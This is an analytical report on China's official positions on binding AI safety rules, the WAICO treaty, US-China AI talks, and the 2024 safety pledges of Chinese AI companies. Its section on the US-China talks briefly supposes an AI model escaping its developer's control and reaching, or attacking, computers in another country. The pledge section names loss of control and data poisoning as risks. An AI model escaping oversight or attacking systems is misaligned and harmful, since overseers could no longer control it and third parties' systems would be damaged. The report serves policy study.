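# China's position on binding international AI safety commitments, and the safety pledges of Chinese AI companies

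## What has China's government said about binding international rules for AI safety?

China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023 the Chinese government has called for international governance of AI and for AI to stay under human control. It issued a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese companies have also made safety pledges of their own, some at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and seventeen companies in a Chinese pledge that December. How far these texts bind the government or the companies depends on the kind of promise each one contains.

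### Kinds of commitment

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state has accepted under international law, usually by treaty. If the state breaks it, other states can hold it legally responsible. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company with no legal penalty for breaking it, so a breach can at most damage the reputation of whoever made it. A state's promise, however firmly worded, is binding only if the state consents to a legal obligation.

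Promises also differ in how specific they are. Suppose China and the United States agreed to act if a model trained in either country could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, as measured by a test both governments had approved. The government of the country where the model was trained would halt its release within seven days, notify the other government, and keep the release halted until new safeguards brought the score back down. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of danger. It has a trigger, an action, a responsible party and a deadline. The principle that "AI should remain under human control" has none of these, so two governments could both affirm it and do entirely different things.

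Verification lets others check whether a commitment is being kept. In the example, each side would want observers at the other's test, or enough access to the other's model to repeat the test. A commitment can be binding without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975 but has no inspectorate.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later China (2023) sent the document to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter. No state signed or ratified it, so it is a statement of policy and creates no legal duty for China or anyone else. Its wording still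 indicates what China would want a later rule to contain and whom that rule would address.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) introduces its provisions with the phrase "we would like to suggest". The provisions mostly use "should", with some "oppose", "call for" and "support". "Must" appears once, in a sentence about developing AI for good. In the Chinese version, which China (2025) submitted alongside the English to a UN commission on science and technology, the word is 应. The translators rendered 应 as "should" in the other provisions that use it, so the "must" carries no extra force.

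China recommended that "we should respect other countries' national sovereignty" and strictly abide by their laws when supplying them with AI. The Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of the receiving country's law. Companies that sell abroad already have to obey local law, so the provision adds little to their existing duties. It does establish that each receiving country should write its own rules.

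In the sentence on human control, by contrast, China addressed developers. It wrote that "R&D entities should" make AI more explainable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it gave no matching task to the governments that supervise them. China did not define control, explain how to tell when a developer had lost it, or set any consequence.

In the same paragraph of the Initiative, China wrote that "we should promote the establishment of" a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. This is only an aim, but it is the closest the Initiative comes to an if-then commitment, because a model's risk level could be the condition that triggers action. However, China did not name the levels, say who would do the testing, or say what should happen to a model at the highest risk level.

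The document uses sharper language about technological blocs. In it, China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". It does not name the United States, which had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips the day before Xi spoke. These statements of position oblige no one. They are the document's most specific passages about state conduct, and they concern the conduct of states other than China.

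Finally, China offered to "support discussions" at the UN about creating an international body for AI governance. Read literally, this is support for discussing an institution, so it is also an aim. The Initiative does not set out the body's powers, including whether it could inspect a laboratory. It does call for decisions to be made gradually, by consensus, and "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A consensus rule would give every state, including China, a veto.

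China also called for sharing AI technologies under open-source terms, which is in tension with the promise of control. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once a developer releases such a model, it cannot recall the copies, so a later promise to halt the model would be nearly meaningless. China listed both goals without ranking them.

### From Bletchley to the 2025 Action Plan

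Two weeks after Xi's speech, on 1 November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at a summit convened by Britain. The declaration went further in describing risks than the Initiative, which speaks only of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. But they resolved only to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop domestic policies that might differ by country, and meet again. They also said that developers had an especially strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The declaration was a political text, not a treaty, and did not require any signatory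 to test a model, report a result or restrain a company.

China's signature shows that its government was willing to endorse a warning of catastrophe from frontier AI alongside the United States and the United Kingdom, and to do so outside the United Nations.

Later texts issued in China used language similar to the Initiative's. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 has firmer verbs ("we agree", "we resolve", even "we decide"), but a conference issued it, and it does not identify which governments "we" covers. In September 2024, China supported "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" under the UN, in a plan mostly about helping developing countries use AI. In the same plan, China undertook to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. This is the Chinese government's only undertaking with both a number and a deadline in the four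 texts that China submitted to the UN commission.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025, has thirteen points, most of them about infrastructure, data, energy and industrial use. The tenth, on safety, repeats the call for testing by risk and adds two items that the Initiative lacks: "the sharing of information" about AI safety risks and threats, and the development of an emergency response to them. The Chinese text is slightly more concrete, calling for mechanisms to share threat information and handle emergencies. Both would be useful. For example, if a developer in one country found that its model could defeat a common safeguard, a working channel would let others prepare for the same problem. But the plan introduces these measures with "we need to promote" and "we need to explore", and it does not specify which incidents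 states should report, to whom, or how fast.

A second addition, in the point on capacity building, may matter more in the long run. China encouraged leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results, which it can do confidently only if it knows how the other tests. This is the closest the Action Plan comes to verification, but China presented it as help for developing countries and proposed no check on the leading developers.

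In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a later plan that again focused on development. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), from the Shanghai government, lists the measures, including more high-quality data, better access to computing power and the promotion of open-source AI.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons, with conditions

China has spoken of binding law in one area of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. States have discussed these weapons since the 2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument on them "when conditions are ripe". A year later, in its *Statement by Chinese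 Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, China's delegation described some of these conditions, saying that states should first reach consensus on what counts as such a weapon and on the scope of the regulation. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the convention's members, dated a few weeks later, endorsed further expert talks but did not mention a binding treaty.

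The condition about definitions is weightier than it looks. In 2018 China proposed a definition with five essential features, which the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* sets out:

- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way of stopping the device once someone has activated it
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills regardless of conditions or targets
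- the ability to learn and expand its own functions

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to qualify, a ban would not cover one that has an off switch or picks its targets well. Few armies would want to build a weapon that meets all five, so China could support a ban with almost no effect on its own programmes. In 2022 it suggested that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. But lethality and the absence of human control were again first on its list of what makes a weapon unacceptable.

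The expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explained that this left open whether the result would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. That appears to meet at least the first half of China's condition. Instead of starting treaty negotiations, the states meeting in Geneva in November agreed to two more years of discussion. Arab News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome and that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States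 in particular.

### What China asks for in other fields

The arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025 allows a comparison across technologies, because it covers weapons old and new in one document. Put beside the UN statement on autonomous weapons and the Initiative, it gives this picture:

| Field | What China asks for | Checks or conditions |
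|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A legally binding protocol to the existing convention | "An effective verification mechanism" |
| Material for nuclear weapons | A treaty banning its production | International verification; all key states take part |
| Weapons in outer space | A legally binding instrument; China and Russia submitted a draft in 2008 and updated it in 2014 | None stated |
| Cyberspace | New international legal instruments | "When condition permits" |
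| Autonomous weapons | A legally binding instrument | "When the conditions are mature", after agreement on definition and scope |
| Military AI in general | An inclusive international mechanism and a governance framework | "Broad consensus" |
| Civilian frontier AI | UN discussions on an international institution | None stated |

China accepts binding rules on chemical weapons. According to the same white paper, it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. For military AI, the white paper instead contains principles: humans should bear ultimate responsibility, weapons should remain under human control, and China "does not and will not" engage in an AI arms race. China made a similar distinction in a 2025 disarmament speech. It supported a binding document on outer space and was open to "even a legal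 instrument on data security", while on military AI it asked countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude".

In June 2026 the State Council Information Office issued a broader white paper on global governance. In it, China called for a global AI cooperation organisation (TRT World, *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*) and insisted on the UN's "central" role in governing new fields (Wang, *The white paper making China's case for new rules*). In the preface, it urged states to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel".

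In the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the 2024 and 2025 action plans and the arms control white paper, China neither endorsed nor rejected a binding treaty on the safety of frontier AI models. It also did not propose a risk threshold, which is a level of risk that a developer declares in advance to be intolerable unless mitigated.

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that China emphasises the UN because it wants universal rules and distrusts those that a club of rich countries writes and then applies to everyone else. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the Initiative as a normative foundation that should keep AI governance from becoming a tool of technological containment. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The demand for a UN forum recurs in nearly every text, and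 the chip controls give China a concrete reason to fear exclusive groups. It would also explain why China, like the United States, stayed out of a declaration on responsible military AI, as Geopolitechs reported in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Bletchley fits this reading less well, because China signed the declaration there even though it was a British summit with a selective guest list.

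The other reading is that general language suits China because it leaves Chinese developers free of foreign checks, though Beijing regulates them at home. *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, makes this argument about military AI. It says China would probably interpret "human control" as a person supervising an autonomous system, with the power to step in, rather than approving each attack. That would leave ample room for autonomous swarms under norms that China had defined for itself. The think tank is equally suspicious of China's binding proposals. It regards the proposed treaty on no first use of nuclear weapons as a "poison pill" for Washington, whose alliances rest on the threat to use them. If that is right, China's enthusiasm for treaties elsewhere is weak evidence that it would limit itself. Jamestown Foundation's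 *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* finds that the 2025 white paper shows an ambition to shape the rules in new fields, which is consistent with either reading.

The two readings are compatible up to a point, since a state can sincerely prefer the UN and also like how slowly the UN moves. They differ on what China would do if a universal forum proposed a precise, checkable rule. For frontier AI, the evidence so far favors the second reading. China can be explicit when it wants a treaty, as with biological weapons, and it has even drafted one for outer space. Yet three years after the Initiative, it has not said what a model would have to do before anyone should stop it. This may be partly because the field is young, as the draft space treaty came half a century after the first satellite. The autonomous weapons talks should give a clearer answer sooner. With a definition agreed and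 two more years of discussion ahead, China will either support opening negotiations on a binding text or have to explain which of its conditions is still unmet.

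## Do the World AI Cooperation Organization and the talks with Washington bind China to anything?

Unlike the Global AI Governance Initiative and the action plans that followed it, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based on a treaty, which China ratified in November 2026. A treaty can require members to pay dues and accept voting rules without limiting the AI that they or their companies build, and published accounts of the WAICO agreement describe only organisational duties of this kind. China's talks with the United States have dealt more directly with the dangers of AI, but so far they have produced summaries, announcements and remarks to reporters rather than a treaty.

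### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. At first it sounded like a standards body. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By June 2026, when officials in Beijing announced they were speeding up preparations, the emphasis had moved to development. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

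Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

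WAICO did not yet legally exist when President Xi Jinping announced its creation at the opening of the 2026 conference, the day after the signing. Signing a treaty usually shows that a state intends to join, and the state consents to the obligations by ratifying it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that under Article 15 the agreement takes effect only after three states ratify it.

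The standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was "taking the lead to ratify" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026), which suggests that no other state had ratified it yet. The agreement is not in force unless at least two more states have ratified it since.

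Until then, international law requires China only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. These are so broad that it is hard to think of an AI model whose release would defeat them.

### What members would owe

These are the main articles, according to Magliveras. The last column gives the duty each creates for a member once the agreement is in force.

| Article | Provision | Duty on a member |
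|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the AI divide, address risks together | None specific |
| 3 | Functions, for civilian AI only: match supply with demand, build capacity, align rules and technical standards, encourage open-source AI, support the UN process | None specific |
| 5–6 | A Council that takes decisions, with an elected chair, and a Secretariat | None specific |
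| 7 | Decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority | Accept that the others can outvote it |
| 9 | Funding from members and from approved outside donors | Pay an annual contribution |
| 10 | Membership open to any state, with the Council's approval | None specific |
| 17 | Withdrawal by written notice | Give at least a year's notice and settle its dues |

Only the last purpose listed in Article 2 concerns danger. It is for members to address AI's risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. China would not breach that article if a Chinese company released a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen. Article 10 sets no conditions for joining, so a state can become a member without regulating its developers or testing their models. The organisation's work excludes military AI.

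Neither Magliveras nor *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, mentions any risk threshold, inspections or duty to report accidents in the agreement. Summaries can leave things out, but Magliveras is detailed enough to explain that the dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, so he would very likely have mentioned an inspectorate.

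Neither account describes a way of settling disputes between members. China's decision to ratify the agreement, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservation. China has often entered a reservation when joining treaties that send disputes to the International Court of Justice. The lack of one here is slight evidence that the WAICO agreement has no such clause, or at least none that worried Beijing.

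The voting rule is more surprising, because China asked for decisions by consensus in the Global AI Governance Initiative but has accepted that it can lose a vote in WAICO. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and if they cannot reach consensus after every effort, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members ratify, a quorum would be 26. If only those 26 attended and all voted, 18 could carry a decision over China's objection.

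Magliveras worries about the opposite case, in which only three states have ratified, two attend, and one vote is enough. Both would actually have to agree, because one vote is less than two-thirds of two. His broader concern still holds, since an organisation with three members could in effect be a bilateral arrangement.

Losing a vote would matter only if the Council could impose obligations on its members. An international organisation has the powers its members give it, and the functions in Article 3 are to align, coordinate, promote and share. None of these lets the Council make law for members. If it adopted a guideline on testing frontier models by 18 votes to 8, China could probably ignore the guideline without breaking the law.

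The funding article allows the organisation to accept contributions from governments, corporations and individuals, and to receive revenue from cooperative projects. An AI developer could therefore help fund a body that discusses the rules for its own products. As safeguards, the Council must approve each contribution, and the money may not distort the organisation's purposes.

### What the organisation is for

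SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation: building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's work on AI governance. Chinese officials have kept to the development theme. In October the Foreign Ministry invited more countries to join and explore ways of building capacity (People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026)). When a journalist asked about the ratification in November, the spokesman said WAICO would focus on "practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South" and did not mention safety.

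WAICO's membership suits that purpose better than it suits controlling frontier AI. SESEC's list of 37 members does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own. China is the only one with companies close to the frontier. A strict WAICO safety rule would therefore restrict Chinese developers but not their American competitors, which gives Beijing a good reason not to propose one.

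Observers disagree about what WAICO will become. SESEC sees it as the product of years of Chinese work on an alternative to existing institutions. It also sees WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will have a real say or just adopt Chinese-led standards. Members could end up adopting those standards without any vote, because a ministry that gets its models, training and technical advice through WAICO will probably test those models the way its suppliers do.

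Magliveras also believes that China is competing to set norms. He repeats a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. The membership only partly fits this, since India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but are not on SESEC's list.

The most hopeful possibility for safety, which Magliveras raises, is that WAICO could produce binding principles and bring them to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Those principles could then become a basis for wider law. He argues that nothing under way at the UN can lead to binding rules on AI, and that no one there is discussing a treaty. Western governments have made little progress on binding rules between states either. By his account, no state has ratified the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights.

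The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for founding an organisation first and adding strict duties later. States founded it in 1957, and the treaty that obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections took effect in 1970. However, the agency's statute provided for inspectors from the start, whereas WAICO would need a new agreement to get them. The countries with most of the frontier AI companies would also have to join.

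On present evidence, WAICO is mainly a channel for development aid that may also spread Chinese standards. A limit on frontier AI that applied to both leading countries, China and the United States, would have to come from elsewhere, most directly from an agreement between them.

### The talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

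The clearest result came that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima. In separate summaries of the meeting, both governments affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear promise in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to match it.

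This commitment is voluntary, since neither president signed anything. It is unusually specific for a Chinese statement on AI because it specifies a decision and who must make it. It is also narrow, since it does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, although a faulty warning could determine the outcome before any human decides. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

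Under President Donald Trump, the United States rejected the kind of global governance that China says it wants. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The day before, however, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Washington's objection to international bodies with authority over AI did not rule out a deal with one other government.

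Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be the more useful of the two, because if an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to say quickly that the attack was not deliberate. But the channel alone does not oblige either government to use it. To create that obligation, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon.

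AI was not among the topics that journalists mentioned when they asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the Shenzhen meeting a week beforehand. They cited Trump's plans to discuss the war with Iran and denuclearisation, and the spokesman said he had no information to offer on the agenda. The leaders did discuss AI, and three accounts of what they said are public:

- Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.
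- China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

The first two come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the third from a Voice of America report. China's wording covers all AI but only restates the Initiative's principle of human control, while Bessent's version is limited to military decisions but is much more demanding. Taken literally, his version would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to every military use of AI, including autonomous weapons, on which China has so far offered only a conditional treaty. No written statement released after the talks contains Bessent's version. Until one does, China or a later American administration can deny any such agreement.

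### Would Beijing keep a narrow agreement?

Some American critics doubt that such talks are worth having, because they expect Beijing to use them to gain time or get chip controls lifted, and then do as it likes. Their doubts have some support, because China has repeatedly cut off contact to punish Washington over other matters. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel is of little use if one side stops answering during a crisis, when both would need it most.

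Supporters of narrow agreements would choose promises whose breach the other side can detect and respond to in kind, so their case does not depend on trusting Beijing. The closest test so far is a promise Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. That commitment was also voluntary, but American security firms could watch for breaches in their clients' networks. One firm, FireEye, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. In 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China's hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

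Both camps can cite that episode in their favor. China probably did not keep its commitment for long, but Washington found out. It could not have detected a breach of a promise to use AI responsibly.

China is also bound by a 2009 agreement with Russia, extended in 2020, under which each country warns the other before launching ballistic missiles. A similar agreement with Washington on AI incidents would be narrow enough to negotiate, and it would not require either country to accept the other's view of how AI should develop. But it would be harder to check. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but if a Chinese or American company lost control of a model inside its own data centre, the other government might learn of it only from a leak, or when the model reached computers in its own country.

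## What did Chinese AI companies promise in 2024?

Chinese AI companies made two sets of voluntary safety promises in 2024. These promises matter because a developer would usually find out that its model was dangerous before any government did. Zhipu AI (Z.ai), the Beijing developer of the GLM models, joined the Seoul commitments in May. In December, it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Much of the wording is the same, but only the Seoul signatories promised to stop if a model became too dangerous.

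### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit that followed Bletchley. The text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The central ones describe a sequence of steps for each company:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
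2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain the choice with specific examples, and monitor how close the model is to crossing them.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its parameters from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue with it only if the remaining risk would stay below that level.
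5. If no safeguard can achieve this, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them.

This is an if-then commitment, but each company sets its own threshold. The text does not name any severe risks, so one company could set a threshold for help with biological weapons and another could set none. The main protection against meaningless thresholds is a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

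The commitments also apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company a few months behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore no obligations under them. This matters particularly for Chinese developers because American companies had most of the strongest models in 2024.

The commitments provide only weak outside checks. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They would share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They would also explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company could answer that none do. Zhipu AI's home government is China's, which might therefore see details that the British and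 South Korean governments would not. Zhipu AI should also consult the Chinese government, where appropriate, about its thresholds.

### Who signed, and who stayed out

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In a statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, called for "robust safety measures" to align AI with human values, but did not mention risk thresholds or halting development.

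Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory until 7 February 2025, when the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Three of the twenty signatories were then Chinese, though people often still describe Zhipu AI as the only one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the pledge's main deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation group METR, still included all three Chinese companies among the signatories that had not published a framework.

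The organisers had tried to recruit more Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, adds that the companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest, but he does not explain why they were absent.

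Seven months after Seoul, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek all signed a Chinese pledge that included safety testing and transparency, so those parts of the Seoul text were probably not what kept them from signing it. The reason may have been the thresholds, the foreign hosts or short notice. Beijing does not seem to have forbidden companies to join, since three start-ups did.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

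The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry consortium, launched its own pledge on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The pledge's English text has six clauses (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024).

In the first, companies promise to appoint a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team and manage risk from development through to deployment. They also promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", the closest thing in the pledge to a risk threshold. In the Chinese version that the cybersecurity news site Secrss (2025) reproduced the following July, the phrase is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs". The pledge sets no consequences for failing to meet these baselines.

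In the same clause, the signatories promised to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a promise that is not in the Seoul text. This matters for companies such as DeepSeek that release open-weight models. But the signatories did not say which measures would be appropriate, or whether a model could ever be too dangerous to release openly.

In the second clause, companies promise to red-team their models before each release or update, which means having experts attack them to find weaknesses. For large models, they will give priority to testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are sensible places to look for serious mistakes, but testing whether a model gives sound medical advice would not show whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

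The third and fourth clauses deal with more conventional security. In the third, companies promise to check their training data for poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material, to encrypt users' data, and to stop models from leaking it. In the fourth, which covers the hardware and software that AI systems run on, they promise to simulate attacks on their own infrastructure and prepare emergency procedures, with clear responsibilities and improvements afterwards. These are the only emergency procedures in the pledge, and they are for security incidents in the infrastructure. They would not apply if a model passed every security check and then proved able to design a weapon.

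In the fifth clause, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and clearly describe what a model can do, where it is useful and where it falls short. They can warn the public of risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a company could probably fulfil that part of the promise with a paragraph in its terms of service.

In the sixth clause, the companies promise to research frontier AI risks, especially in agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and in "embodied intelligence", AI that operates robots and other machines. The clause lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" as risks. The last of these is the pledge's only reference to loss of control. The companies promise to study the problem and share their findings, but they do not say what they would do if they found it in one of their own models.

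The seventeen signatories were:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI
- the older AI companies Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the security company 360
- the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

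The English list translates some registered names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are on the list. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, signed neither pledge in 2024. Singer groups it with DeepSeek as a rival to OpenAI.

### The missing if-then

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
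|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models | AI models in general, with their data and infrastructure |
| Severe risks named | None; each company identifies its own | None; "uncontrollable elements" are a research topic |
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | "Realistic safety risk baselines", undefined |
| Duty to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
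| Publication | A safety framework | Safety measures; each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Outside checks | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |

A company that signed the Chinese commitments could find that its model was extremely dangerous and release it anyway without breaking any specific promise about testing. Under the Seoul commitments, that release would break a promise if the company had set a threshold for that danger.

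The omission of thresholds was probably deliberate. Singer argues that the similar and sometimes identical wording of the two texts is good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. If so, its drafters had seen a text that included thresholds. Singer suggests they left them out because China wants AI to drive growth. Red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it embraced AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had raised fears of lasting damage. He offers this explanation only as a possibility and has no evidence from the drafters.

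A simpler explanation, compatible with his, is that many of the seventeen signatories do not build frontier models. Megvii, for instance, is best known for facial recognition. A text that a telecom operator and a security company could sign alongside DeepSeek would tend towards duties that all of them could carry out, such as encrypting data.

### The ministry behind the pledge

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AIIA and oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the pledge and provides the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA. According to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a former vice minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and the alliance has 1,439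 member organisations.

Singer argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. CAICT acted as though it expected results. According to Concordia AI, it asked signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. When it did so, it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, which both contain thresholds.

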